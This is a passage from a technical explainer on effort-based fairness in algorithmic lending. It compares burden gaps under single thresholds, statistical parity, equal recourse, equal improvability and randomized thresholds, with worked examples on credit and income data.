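where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. In the main example, the means are 50 and 60 and both standard deviations are 10. The single threshold of 60.9, which accepts about 30% of all applicants, gives z = 1.09 for group 0 and z = 0.09 for group 1. The burdens are 11.6 and 4.5 points.

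### One threshold for both groups

With a single threshold, the burden gap is the area between the two cumulative curves:

B0(t) − B1(t) = ∫ [F0(x) − F1(x)] dx, for x up to t.

Under feature bias, F0 is above F1, so the gap is positive, and raising the threshold widens it by adding more area between the two curves. Milli and colleagues proved both results for qualified people, and Keswani and Celis extended the first to any chosen sub-population.

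The formula also shows how fast the gap grows. Each extra point on the threshold adds about F0(t) − F1(t) to the burden gap, which is the difference between the groups' selection rates at that threshold. In the main example:

| Single threshold | Burden, group 0 | Burden, group 1 | Burden gap | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 14% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 34% |
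| 60 | 10.8 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 34% |
| 70 | 20.1 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 14% |
| 80 | 30.0 | 20.1 | 9.9 | 2% |

As the threshold rises, the burden gap approaches 10 points, the difference between the groups' average scores, because nearly everyone has to make up the full distance to the threshold. A threshold of 80 accepts almost no one from either group, so it looks nearly fair when judged by the difference in selection rates, but its burden gap is the largest in the table. The ratio between the burdens falls as the threshold rises, from about 10 to 1 at 40 to 1.5 to 1 at 80, so a stricter lender widens the disparity only if it is measured as a difference.

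The result does not require every point to take the same effort. The gap is positive as long as people who start lower need more effort to reach the same threshold. For the gap to grow with the threshold, Milli and colleagues also assume that starting one point lower adds at least as much effort when the threshold is higher. This condition holds when every point takes the same effort.

A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming also widens the burden gap. In the 2003 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that this gap between Black and white borrowers who repaid rose with the threshold at every cost per point they tried. They put the usual threshold for prime-rate loans at 58 on the 0 to 100 scale. Interpolating from the Federal Reserve Board's figures for the whole population gives burdens of about 34 points for Black people and 15 for white people at that threshold.

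### Parity and the spread of scores

Under parity, the lender rejects the same share r of each group, so it helps to write the burden in terms of quantiles. Let Q(u) be the group's u quantile. The threshold is then Q(r), and a rejected person at quantile u needs Q(r) − Q(u) points. The burden is

B = ∫ [Q(r) − Q(u)] du, for u from 0 to r.

If everyone in the group scored 10 points lower, Q(r) and Q(u) would both fall by 10 and their difference would stay the same. Under parity, a group's burden therefore depends only on how far its rejected members are below the group's own threshold, not on the general level of its scores. Keswani and Celis derive the same result from the average distance to the threshold among rejected people.

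If the groups' scores differ only by a shift, parity therefore equalizes their burdens exactly. In the main example, the parity thresholds of 55.2 for group 0 and 65.2 for group 1 give each group a burden of 7.1 points, compared with 11.6 for group 0 and 4.5 for group 1 under the single threshold. The next table keeps the same means and 30% selection rate but varies group 0's standard deviation. Group 1's threshold stays at 65.2 and its burden at 7.1.

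| Standard deviation, group 0 | Threshold, group 0 | Average distance among rejected members of group 0 | Burden, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.6 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 57.9 | 15.3 | 10.7 |

With a standard deviation of 15, group 0 needs 1.5 times as much effort as group 1, even though the lender accepts 30% of both groups. Group 0's threshold is 7.4 points lower, but its rejected members score on average 12.5 points lower than group 1's, so the lower threshold makes up for only part of the difference. With a standard deviation of 5, group 0's threshold is 12.6 points lower and its rejected members score only 7.5 points lower on average, so group 1 needs more effort.

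Parity can still help group 0 when it does not equalize the burdens. With a standard deviation of 15, a single threshold that accepts 30% of all applicants would leave a burden gap of about 9 points, and parity reduces it to 3.6. With a standard deviation of 5, the gap would be about 5 points under a single threshold, and parity reverses it to 3.6 points.

Normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so these two cases do not satisfy the strict definition of feature bias. Uniform distributions, which spread scores evenly over a range, show that the result does not depend on the crossing. For a uniform distribution of width w, the burden under parity is r²w/2. If group 0's scores run from 20 to 80 and group 1's from 50 to 90, there is feature bias at every score, and at a selection rate of 30% (r = 0.7) the burden is 14.7 points for group 0 and 9.8 for group 1. If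 the ranges are 20 to 60 and 30 to 90, there is still feature bias, but the burden is 9.8 points for group 0 and 14.7 for group 1.

A group's standard deviation can be a poor guide to its burden when distributions have different shapes, because scores above the threshold do not affect the burden. If the best applicant in the original group 0 scored 100 instead of 80, the group's standard deviation would rise, but its burden under parity would still be 11 points. If the weakest applicant scored 0 instead of 20, the burden would rise to 13.

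The burden gap also depends on how selective the lender is. If scores are normally distributed, a group's burden under parity is its standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends only on the selection rate. It is 0.05 when the lender accepts 90% of each group, 0.40 at 50%, 0.71 at 30% and 1.33 at 10%. A group with a standard deviation of 15 therefore has one and a half times the burden of a group with a standard deviation of 10 at any selection rate, but the gap between them grows from 0.2 points when the lender accepts 90% to 6.6 points when it accepts 10%.

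Barrainkua and colleagues warn that an institution can close the burden gap by making things harder for the better-off group without helping anyone else. In the main example, a lender could keep group 0's threshold at 60.9 and raise group 1's to 70.9. It would then accept 14% of each group, and both burdens would be 11.6 points. This satisfies parity and removes the burden gap, but no one is better off than under the single threshold. They therefore recommend also looking at the burden of the worst-off group, which stays at 11.6 here but falls to 7.1 when the lender accepts 30% of each group.

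The cancellation in the quantile formula assumes that the effort of raising a score depends only on the distance. If points take more effort higher up the scale, group 1 needs more effort to cover the same distance. For example, if effort is the difference between the squares of the new and old scores, x'² − x², the parity thresholds in the main example leave group 1 with a burden about a fifth larger than group 0's. Group 0 would have the larger burden if the first few points took the most effort, for instance because people with very low scores cannot get the credit they need to build a record.

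### When points cost one group more

Cost bias multiplies the burden. If a point takes effort a0 in group 0 and a1 in group 1, and scores are normal, the burdens under parity are proportional to a0σ0 and a1σ1, so parity equalizes them only if these two products are equal. For example, a group with a standard deviation of 10 that needs 1.5 times as much effort per point has the same burden as a group with a standard deviation of 15.

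Cost bias can produce a burden gap even if the groups' scores have the same distribution. A single threshold then satisfies parity, but the disadvantaged group's burden is κ times the other's, where κ is the ratio of the costs. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap is κ − 1 times the advantaged group's burden and therefore never shrinks as the threshold rises. Parity cannot reduce this gap because the selection rates are already equal.

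With a single threshold, feature bias and cost bias make each other worse. In the main example, feature bias alone produces an effort gap of 7.1 points at a threshold of 60.9. If both groups had group 1's scores but group 0 needed 1.5 times as much effort per point, the gap would be 2.2. Together the two biases produce a gap of 12.9, more than the sum of the separate gaps, because group 0 needs more effort per point and is also farther from the threshold.

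The effort required of each group can differ even when a rule treats everyone alike. Milli and colleagues cite research on universities that let both men and women delay their tenure decision by a year after having a child. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew. The suggested reason is that women still do more of the childcare, so men got more research done in the extra year.

In Hu and colleagues' model, a person makes a change if the value of acceptance, minus the felt cost of the change, is at least the value of rejection. One group can therefore be at a disadvantage because it has to spend more, because the same spending hurts more, or because it gains less from acceptance. A $500 course, for example, is a bigger sacrifice for someone with little money, a difference that is missed when the burden is measured in points or dollars.

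Hu and colleagues also show how unequal costs lead to errors when the lender must use a single threshold. Suppose that people in both groups are qualified if they score at least 60 before buying any points, and that members of group 1 will buy up to 10 points but members of group 0 only up to 5. A threshold of 70 sorts group 1 perfectly but shuts out qualified members of group 0 who start between 60 and 65. A threshold of 65 sorts group 0 perfectly but lets in unqualified members of group 1 who start between 55 and 60. Any threshold in between makes some errors of both kinds. A sensible lender stays within this range, so all its errors favour group 1, which has lower costs. Separate thresholds of 65 for group 0 and 70 for group 1 would avoid these errors, but Hu and colleagues assume that the lender isn't allowed to use them.

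Subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave it worse off, because the lender may respond by raising its threshold. In one example from Hu and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 1 and the lender starts with a threshold of 0.398. The lender then benefits from paying 44% of group 0's costs and raising the threshold to 0.546. To gain acceptance, which is worth 1, a member of group 0 who starts at 0.35 pays 0.47 without the subsidy and 0.99 with it. Some qualified members of group 0 no longer get in. Members of group 1 also lose, since they face the higher threshold without a subsidy, and only the lender gains. Hu and colleagues do not say that subsidies usually have this effect, and a lender can avoid it by promising not to accept fewer people.

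### Whether a small burden gap requires a high selection rate

Keswani and Celis write that, under feature bias, a selection rate for group 0 at least as high as group 1's is "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a low burden gap. The examples with different spreads confirm that it is not sufficient, but two uniform distributions show that it is not necessary.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
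| Range of scores | 40 to 60 | 45 to 95 |
| Threshold | 52.6 | 65 |
| Share accepted | 37% | 60% |
| Average distance among the rejected | 6.3 | 10 |
| Burden | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Group 0 faces feature bias at every score, and the lender accepts a much smaller share of group 0 than of group 1, yet the two groups' burdens are equal. More people in group 0 fall short of their threshold, but they fall short by less. If the lender lowered group 0's threshold to 50, it would still accept only 50% of the group, and the group's burden would be 2.5 points, well below group 1's.

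In the table, the lender accepts a smaller share of group 0 than of group 1, even though group 0's threshold is more than 12 points lower. This contradicts the first step of their argument, that if the lender accepts a smaller share of group 0, group 0's threshold must be similar to group 1's or higher. From that step and group 0's lower scores, they conclude that group 0's rejected members would have further to go.

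Under feature bias, equal burdens require a lower threshold for group 0. By the single-threshold theorem, group 0 has the larger burden when both groups face the same threshold, and raising its threshold increases that burden. But a lower threshold does not guarantee a higher selection rate.

The remark does hold if group 0's scores are at least as spread out below the cut-off as group 1's. Group 0's burden is then at least as large at equal selection rates, so the lender has to accept more of its members to bring the burden down. The simulation by Keswani and Celis meets this condition, since group 0's standard deviation is twice group 1's. In the normal example, matching group 1's burden of 7.1 points would mean accepting 44% of group 0 if its standard deviation is 15, but only 8% if its standard deviation is 5.

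### Effort needed and effort spent

To compare burden with effort spent, suppose acceptance is worth 5 points of effort, so people move at most 5 points. The lender sets thresholds that accept 30% of each group before anyone responds, then keeps them fixed. Where a group's scores are centered again makes no difference, so the table lists groups only by standard deviation.

| Standard deviation | Burden | Share of rejected people within 5 points of the threshold | Effort spent, per member of the group |
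|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 55% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 27% | 0.49 |
| 15 | 10.7 | 18% | 0.32 |

Ranking the groups by the effort they need gives the opposite order from ranking them by the effort they exert. A group with a standard deviation of 15 needs 50% more effort than one with a standard deviation of 10 but exerts about a third less. People who move cover about two and a half points each in all three groups, but fewer people in the group with the larger standard deviation are close enough to the threshold for moving to be worthwhile. That group exerts more effort than the group with a standard deviation of 10 only if people are willing to move more than about 24 points.

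Low effort is a sign of exclusion here, as rising effort was in the first example, because 82% of the rejected members of the group with a standard deviation of 15 are too far from the threshold to try to reach it.

High effort can also be a sign of advantage. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, model two groups that differ in how easily they can change their features and see only a noisy version of the scoring rule. In the paper's numerical example, with no noise, the group that can change more easily puts in 0.375 units of effort per person and the other group 0.167, because improving is easier for the first group. Its net gain, after subtracting effort, is also larger. But if people treat the noisy rule as the true one, the first group wastes more effort on features that hardly affect the score. Once the standard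 deviation of the noise exceeds about 0.67, compared with true weights of 1 and 0.5, the first group's net gain is smaller than the other's.

Payoffs combine the value of acceptance with the effort spent, so they avoid some of these problems. Milli and colleagues note that the payoff gap under a single threshold is still never negative, but it need not grow as the threshold rises. If the threshold is high enough, almost everyone in both groups gives up, so both groups' payoffs, and the gap between them, are close to zero.

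### Which measure answers which question

The moral case for caring about burden is largely about agency. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, argue that people should be able to act to change a decision against them, and that an institution should not give one group a realistic way to do this and another only a token one. They average the distance over rejected people only. Under parity, this does not change which group has the larger burden, because the lender rejects the same share of each group.

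Gupta and colleagues reject the complaint that equalizing recourse "lowers the bar" for disadvantaged people, because the complaint assumes the bar was in the right place to begin with. Like the case for separate thresholds, this reply is strongest when the score underrates group 0. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) is more cautious. Rejected applicants in one group may be further from the threshold for reasons that bear on repayment, so an effort gap is a reason to ask whether the lender could reduce the burden without taking on much more risk, but is not by itself evidence of unfair treatment.

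Effort spent, by contrast, measures how much time and money people actually lose because of the rule. These losses can outlast the decision. Milli and colleagues point out that someone who borrowed to meet a higher standard may still be paying off the debt after being accepted. Effort that is pure manipulation is also a waste for society, so a low figure is welcome unless it comes from people giving up.

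Groups can also be compared by what a fixed amount of effort can achieve. *Equal Improvability* (2022) requires that rejected people in each group have the same chance of acceptance if they make a suitable effort. The third column of the table shows these chances when effort is limited to 5 points. They range from 18% to 55%, so parity does not satisfy this requirement either. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (2019) makes a similar distinction. Its "threshold-reward unfairness" compares the effort groups need to reach a given reward, and its "bounded-effort unfairness" compares the reward they can get for a given effort.

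All of these measures concern future effort. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) instead proposes that people who have made similar efforts in the past should receive similar predictions, whatever their group. This is closer to the principle that people should get what they deserve. Someone who has worked hard to get from 20 to 50 may deserve credit for it, but the burden formula treats them the same as someone who has always been at 50.

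Group averages can also conflict with comparisons between individuals. In a test on 1,000 loan applicants, *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) finds that men and women with the same true outcome and a similar predicted risk can need different amounts of effort, even if the model ignores gender. When there is a single score and each point takes the same effort, comparing people with equal scores ignores the distributions and measures only the difference between the thresholds. With a standard deviation of 15 for group 0 and 10 for group 1, a person who scores 50 needs 7.9 more points under parity in group 0 and 15.2 in group 1. Yet group 0 has the larger burden on average. A critic who thinks that people with equal scores should face equal demands can use these numbers to argue that parity favours group 0, while someone who cares about the group's overall access can use them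 to argue that it does not go far enough.

### Everyone or only the qualified

A burden gap can appear or disappear depending on whether the average includes unqualified people. In the earlier example where 70% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 are qualified, qualified people score the same on average in both groups, and so do unqualified people. The burdens in points are:

| | Everyone, group 0 | Everyone, group 1 | Only the qualified, group 0 | Only the qualified, group 1 |
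|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 50 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Parity thresholds of 44.9 and 55.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Under the single threshold, group 0's burden is twice group 1's when measured over everyone, but the burdens are equal among qualified people. Statistical parity makes group 0's burden smaller than group 1's by both measures. If the score is too low by the same amount for everyone in group 0 and the groups are otherwise alike, parity equalizes the burdens by both measures, so the choice of measure makes no difference.

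Milli and colleagues prefer to count only the effort of qualified people because a loan can harm a borrower who defaults, so it is unclear whether easier acceptance helps unqualified applicants. Barrainkua and colleagues argue instead that when qualified people have to make an effort, they do so because of the lender's mistake. They add that equal opportunity does not guarantee equal burdens among the qualified, just as statistical parity does not guarantee equal burdens overall. The same share of qualified people may fall short in both groups, but those in one group may be further from the threshold or need more effort to cover the same distance.

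Measuring the burden only over qualified people makes sense when effort is pure manipulation, since there is little reason to help unqualified applicants appear qualified. It makes less sense when effort can lead to real improvement, because people who are not yet qualified then have the most to gain. It also requires trustworthy labels. A lender that judges parity by the burden over everyone should also report the burden over qualified people whenever it has reliable data on outcomes.

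## Thresholds set to equalise effort, tested on credit and income data

A lender usually can't accept equal shares of both groups and also make acceptance equally hard to reach. If scores are normally distributed and every point takes the same effort, the burdens under parity are proportional to the groups' standard deviations, as shown earlier. So when the standard deviations differ, equal selection rates lead to unequal burdens unless the lender accepts everyone.

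A threshold z standard deviations above a group's mean gives a burden of σ·h(z), where h(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z). To equalize the burdens, the lender has to choose thresholds for which σ0·h(z0) = σ1·h(z1). Take a standard deviation of 15 for group 0 and 10 for group 1. If the lender accepts 30% of group 1, h(z1) is 0.715, so h(z0) must be 0.477. That puts group 0's threshold 0.147 standard deviations above its mean, where the lender accepts 44% of the group. Other selection rates give:

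| Share of group 1 accepted | Burden in both groups | Share of group 0 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.3 | 22% |
| 30% | 7.1 | 44% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 62% |
| 70% | 1.9 | 78% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 93% |

These figures don't depend on the groups' means.

With other score distributions, both requirements can be met at a particular selection rate. Suppose group 1's scores are spread evenly from 20 to 100, while half of group 0's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 50 and the other half from 50 to 75. Thresholds of 71.6 for group 1 and 57.3 for group 0 then accept about 35% of each group, and both burdens are 16.7 points. At any other selection rate, thresholds that satisfy parity give the two groups different burdens.

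### A limit on the burden gap

Keswani and Celis propose training classifiers with a limit on the burden gap. Their Theorem 3.3 relates this gap to quantities that a lender can calculate from its data. Let t0 and t1 be the thresholds, H the selection rate of group 0 minus that of group 1, and P0 the share of group 0 that the lender rejects. For each group, let E be the sum of the rejected people's scores divided by the size of the whole group. Finally, let a and b be the smallest and largest amounts of effort that a person can save by starting one point higher. The burden gap is then at most

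−a·t1·H + (b·t0 − a·t1)·P0 + a·E1 − b·E0.

Swapping a and b gives the smallest possible gap. The first term reflects the difference in selection rates, the second reflects the difference in thresholds, and the last two reflect the scores of people below their group's threshold. The theorem does not assume feature bias.

If every point takes one unit of effort, a and b are both 1 and the formula gives the gap exactly. For the twenty applicants in the first example, the terms are:

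| | Single threshold of 60 | Thresholds of 55 and 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates: −t1·H | 18 | 0 |
| Thresholds: (t0 − t1)·P0 | 0 | −9 |
| Scores of the rejected: E1 − E0 | −9 | 9 |
| Burden gap | 9 | 0 |

The separate terms mean little on their own. Adding 100 to everyone's score and to the threshold would change the first column to 48, 0 and −39 without changing the effort anyone needs. The formula therefore does not show that selecting more of group 0 is the only way to reduce the gap.

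To turn the theorem into a training constraint, the lender estimates P0, E0 and E1 from the people a candidate classifier rejects. It then looks for the most accurate classifier whose upper limit is at most a chosen value, such as zero. This constraint can be much stricter than necessary when some points take more effort than others. The upper limit equals b times group 0's burden in points minus a times group 1's. For a cost of x'² − x², Keswani and Celis set a to 2 and b to 100, so group 0's burden in points could be at most a fiftieth of group 1's, and few threshold pairs satisfied this. Yet b should have been even higher, at 200, because the effort saved per point is about 2x and scores go up to 100.

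The constraint printed for the credit data has a plus sign before t1·H. This seems to be a misprint, because the paper's results fit the correct minus sign. With the plus sign, the single threshold of 60 would get a value of −27 and pass, despite its burden gap of 9. Anyone implementing the method should therefore start from the theorem.

The method also works for a score that adds up several features with fixed weights. If effort is proportional to the change in each feature, people can reach the threshold with the least effort by improving whichever feature raises the score most per unit of effort. Dividing their distance from the threshold by that rate gives the effort needed, and the one-feature formula then applies.

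### The simulation

Keswani and Celis first tested the method on the simulated scores mentioned earlier, where group 0's standard deviation is twice group 1's. They trained one classifier to be as accurate as possible with selection rates no more than 40 percentage points apart, and another with burdens no more than 4 points apart. Over 50 repetitions, the first classifier's burden gap grew as they increased the spread of the scores, while the second's stayed close to zero.

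A tolerance of 40 points is too loose to test parity, but the burden formula predicts the same pattern under exact parity. The gap is then (σ0 − σ0/2)·h(z), which is proportional to σ0. For a lender that accepts half of each group, the gap is 4 points when σ0 is 20 and 8 points when σ0 is 40.

### Credit scores

The second experiment used the 2003 credit scores, with Black borrowers as group 0 and white borrowers as group 1. Keswani and Celis tried all 10,000 pairs of whole-number thresholds from 1 to 100 and assumed that every point takes the same effort. Among pairs with nearly equal selection rates, the burden gap ranged from −12 to 30 points. The best pair was 88% accurate without a constraint and 86% accurate with theirs, which left a gap of −0.21. When they measured burden only among people who would not default, accuracy was again 86%, with a gap of −0.03.

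The range of −12 to 30 might suggest that parity often leaves Black borrowers with the larger burden. In fact, this happens only when the lender accepts very few people. Interpolating from the Federal Reserve Board's figures for the same scores gives these results under exact parity:

| Share accepted in each group | Threshold, white | Threshold, Black | Burden, white | Burden, Black | Burden gap |
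|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50 | 17 | 11 | 4 | −7 |
| 25% | 80 | 37 | 29 | 17 | −12 |
| 10% | 92 | 60 | 38 | 36 | −2 |
| 4% | 97 | 80 | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| Almost no one | 100 | 100 | 46 | 74 | 28 |

Under parity, white borrowers have the larger burden unless the lender accepts fewer than about one person in ten. Black borrowers' scores are concentrated near the bottom of the scale, with 53% at 20 or below, so most of those the lender rejects are fairly close to their group's low threshold.

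The next table compares three thresholds for Black borrowers, with the threshold for white borrowers fixed at 58, the usual threshold for prime-rate loans in these data. At that threshold, the lender accepts 47% of white borrowers, whose burden is 15 points.

| Rule | Threshold, Black | Share of Black borrowers accepted | Burden, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 58 | 11% | 34 |
| Equal burden | 34 | 28% | 15 |
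| Parity | 20 | 47% | 6 |

Equal burdens therefore require a much lower threshold for Black borrowers than the single-threshold rule sets, but not as low as parity requires. This reverses the normal example, where group 0 had the more widely spread scores and equal burdens meant accepting more of group 0 than of group 1. It is also a real-data counterexample to the claim that a small burden gap requires selecting at least as large a share of group 0 as of group 1.

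Whether parity succeeds here depends on how one treats a negative gap, where the disadvantaged group needs less effort. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses a one-sided measure that counts any negative gap as zero. By that measure, parity is fair at most selection rates in these data. Keswani and Celis also allow for a negative gap where an institution wants to counter historical inequality. Someone who wants equal effort would object to both positions.

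All of these results depend on assumptions about effort. The scores are ranks, so a point is roughly one percentile of the population, and nobody measured how much effort it takes to gain one. If each point took Black borrowers more than about 2.6 times as much effort as white borrowers, Black borrowers would have the larger burden even under the parity thresholds in the last table. The data also don't show how anyone responds to a threshold. The experiment therefore shows which thresholds would equalise effort under these assumptions, but not whether using them would equalise the effort people actually make.

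### Income data

The third experiment used 2019 survey data on about 251,000 Californians, of whom 93% were white and 7% Black. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Keswani and Celis assumed people could change only three features: weekly hours at a cost of 1 per unit, occupation at a cost of 10, and class of worker, such as private employee or self-employed, at a cost of 100. They also assumed every change cost Black people twice as much. The table shows averages over 100 random splits of the data.

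| Classifier | Black selection rate minus white, in percentage points | Burden gap |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −11 | 2.23 |
| Existing method for parity | −8 | 1.88 |
| Constraint on selection rates | 1 | 1.12 |
| Constraint on the burden gap | 24 | 0.04 |

Equalizing selection rates halved the burden gap, and constraining burden almost removed it. Accuracy fell from 84% without a constraint to 82% with the burden constraint. To equalize burdens, the classifier had to select Black people at a rate 24 percentage points higher than white people, which conflicts considerably with statistical parity.

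The experiment assumes that Black people's costs are double white people's, so it can't separate feature bias from cost bias. If D0 and D1 are the burdens on Black and white people calculated at white people's costs, the gap is 2·D0 − D1. The gap of 1.12 under parity could therefore come entirely from the assumed costs, as it would if D0 and D1 were both 1.12. To bring the gap to zero, the classifier has to make D0 half of D1, which may explain much of the 24-point difference in selection rates. A second run with equal costs would have shown how much of the gap came from the features.

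The effort assigned to changing each feature is also a poor model of manipulation. Working longer hours is the easiest way to raise the score unless another feature has at least ten times as much weight. People who work longer hours generally do earn more, so this is closer to improvement than to manipulation. Nobody applies to be classified as earning over $50,000, so the prediction is only a stand-in for a decision such as whether to grant a loan.

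### Whether lower thresholds invite gaming

If acceptance takes less effort, more people may game the classifier. Keswani and Celis acknowledge this risk but argue that gaming is mainly a problem with noisy features, which predict the outcome only superficially. In their view, an institution that relies on such features has no good reason to let one group manipulate them with less effort than another, particularly if the features already favour the majority. They add that an institution could combine their constraint with a classifier designed to reward real improvement.

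This is a good answer to the complaint that equal burdens are unfair, but it does not show that gaming would stay the same. In the normal example, suppose people are willing to move up to 5 points and group 0 has a standard deviation of 15. About 11% of the group is within 5 points of a single threshold that accepts 30% of all applicants, compared with 12% for the parity threshold and 13% for the threshold that equalizes burdens. Gaming would increase only slightly, because a lower threshold puts acceptance within reach of some people but means others no longer need to move.

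In practice, the lender also has to know something about each group's costs. Keswani and Celis's method requires only a range for the cost per point, not a model of every applicant, but they accept that an inaccurate range would make it less effective. They also assume that applicants know the decision rule, which is often untrue.

### Equal recourse and equal improvability

Two criteria mentioned earlier lead to other thresholds. Equal recourse, from Gupta and colleagues, compares the average distance of each group's rejected people from the threshold, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* also uses this average to define effort parity. *Equal Improvability* compares the share of each group's rejected people who are within reach of acceptance. The table applies these criteria to the normal example, with means of 50 and 60, standard deviations of 15 and 10, and 30% of group 1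 accepted.

| What the lender equalizes | Threshold, group 0 | Share of group 0 accepted | Burden, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 57.9 | 30% | 10.7 |
| Burden | 52.2 | 44% | 7.1 |
| Improvability with 5 points of effort | 49.0 | 53% | 5.5 |
| Recourse | 44.6 | 64% | 3.7 |

Equal recourse requires the largest cut to group 0's threshold here because it averages burden over rejected people only, rather than counting accepted people as having zero burden. When the lender lowers the threshold, the group's burden falls both because fewer people are rejected and because those still rejected have less far to go. Only the second effect reduces the average among the rejected, so the threshold has to fall further.

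Gupta and colleagues enforce equal recourse by penalising the gap in recourse between groups while training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates accepted from rejected people with a boundary. Since moving the boundary changes who is rejected, they retrain repeatedly until the decisions stop changing. They tested this on three credit datasets and one reoffending dataset. With a straight boundary, the gap fell by 52% to 90% in the training data but by only 0% to 29% in new data. A curved boundary did better in new data, reducing the gap by 23% to 55%. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

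The method therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but much of the improvement doesn't carry over to new applicants. The samples were small, at 5,000 people for one dataset and 1,000 for each of the others. The researchers also treated changes to every feature as equally difficult and allowed changes that people can't make, such as to their age, so their distances are a rough guide to real effort.

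Repeated retraining can also make advice to rejected applicants out of date. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated this method over several rounds. In one run, rejected people initially had to raise one of their two feature values, but by round 15 they had to lower both. Someone who had followed the original advice until then would have moved in the wrong direction. Because this was a single simulated run, it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

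Equal improvability is less sensitive to extreme cases than the average distance from the threshold. One person very far below the threshold can dominate that average, but under equal improvability they add only one to the number of people who cannot reach the threshold. The criterion also considers only features that affect the true outcome, such as salary, and excludes those that people could change merely to influence the decision.

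The drawback is that someone has to choose the amount of effort. In the normal example, increasing it from 5 to 20 points raises the share of group 0 that the lender must accept from 53% to 72%. People who would need more than this effort don't affect the result, however far away they are, so a group could satisfy the criterion while many of its members had almost no chance of being accepted.

*Equal Improvability* also proves a connection with parity. The share of a whole group that is rejected but within reach of acceptance equals the share rejected multiplied by the share of those rejected people who are within reach. If any two of these three quantities are equal across groups, so is the third. A lender that satisfies parity therefore satisfies equal improvability only if the same share of each whole group is rejected but within reach. Earlier work on bounded effort had proposed equalizing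 that share.

In tests on real data, satisfying the criterion raised the error rate fairly little. On 195,665 Californian income records, where education was the only feature people could improve, women's and men's chances each differed from the overall chance by at most 3.1 percentage points. One version of the method reduced this to 0.6 points and raised the error rate from 18.4% to 19.3%. On 1,000 German credit records, with people grouped by age, the difference fell from 4.1 points to 1.5 and the error rate rose from 22.0% to 23.7%. The initial differences were small, so these tests provide little evidence of how much closing a large gap would raise the error rate.

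The paper also simulated several rounds in which rejected people improve their scores, and equal improvability brought the groups' distributions together faster than parity or equal recourse did. But the simulation assumes that people make much more effort when they are close to the threshold, which favours a rule that places similar shares of both groups close to their thresholds.

### Randomized thresholds

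Group averages can hide large differences between people who are almost identical. In the earlier example, where each point takes 0.03 units of effort and the threshold is 60, someone who scores 27 spends 0.99 units to reach it, while someone who scores 26 would need 1.02 and gives up. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that any fixed threshold that shuts some people out creates such a jump and therefore violates individual fairness, which they define as a limit on how much outcomes or effort may differ between similar people.

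Their solution is to draw the threshold at random. If every threshold between 50 and 70 is equally likely, the person with a score of 27 has a 52% chance of acceptance and an expected cost of 0.44, while the person with a score of 26 has a 47% chance and an expected cost of 0.40. The lender can use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the most accurate distribution of thresholds that is spread out enough. It can also require parity by using a separate distribution for each group.

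Braverman and Garg had shown that randomness can make strategic classification more accurate and efficient. Zuo and Khalili instead use it to make expected treatment similar. This has a limit because, in their model, people respond to the threshold after the lender has drawn it. Once the lender draws 60, the person at 26 is in the same position as before.

The jump is also in effort spent, not in burden, which is almost equal at 26 and 27 under a fixed threshold (1.02 and 0.99). Randomizing can even increase a group's burden. In a group with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a fixed threshold of 60 accepts half and gives a burden of 4.0 points. A coin toss between thresholds of 50 and 70 also accepts half on average, but the average burden is 5.8 points, because the higher threshold adds more burden than the lower one removes.

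Zuo and Khalili tested their method on 5,000 simulated borrowers from the 2003 credit data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of qualified people accepted and has a maximum of 1. Individual unfairness is the largest difference between two people's chances of acceptance, divided by the distance between their features.

| Rule | F1 score | Individual unfairness | Gap in selection rates, in percentage points |
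|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed single threshold | 0.986 | 4.4 | 36 |
| Widely spread random threshold | 0.975 | 0.1 | 36 |
| Fixed threshold for each group | 0.857 | 21.6 | 12 |
| Random thresholds by group, largest permitted gap 10 points | 0.818 | 1.0 | 11 |
| Random thresholds by group, largest permitted gap 4 points | 0.756 | 1.0 | 5 |

Randomizing a shared threshold left the gap between the groups unchanged, consistent with the earlier proof that such a rule cannot achieve parity under feature bias. Separate random thresholds reduced both kinds of unfairness but lowered performance more. On law school data, even a shared random threshold lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587, so the small loss on credit scores may not be typical.

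The credit experiment is a weak test of strategic behaviour. With the assumed cost of 100 times the squared distance, people will move at most a tenth of a unit, while the most widely spread thresholds span at least 10 units, so almost nobody could do much to change their result. The measure of individual unfairness also treats race as a feature, so two people with the same score but different races count as dissimilar. It therefore does not address the complaint that people with equal scores are treated unequally under separate thresholds.

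In *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) take up that complaint. They argue that if similar people were promised similar treatment, a rejected applicant could copy someone similar who was accepted instead of aiming for a threshold.

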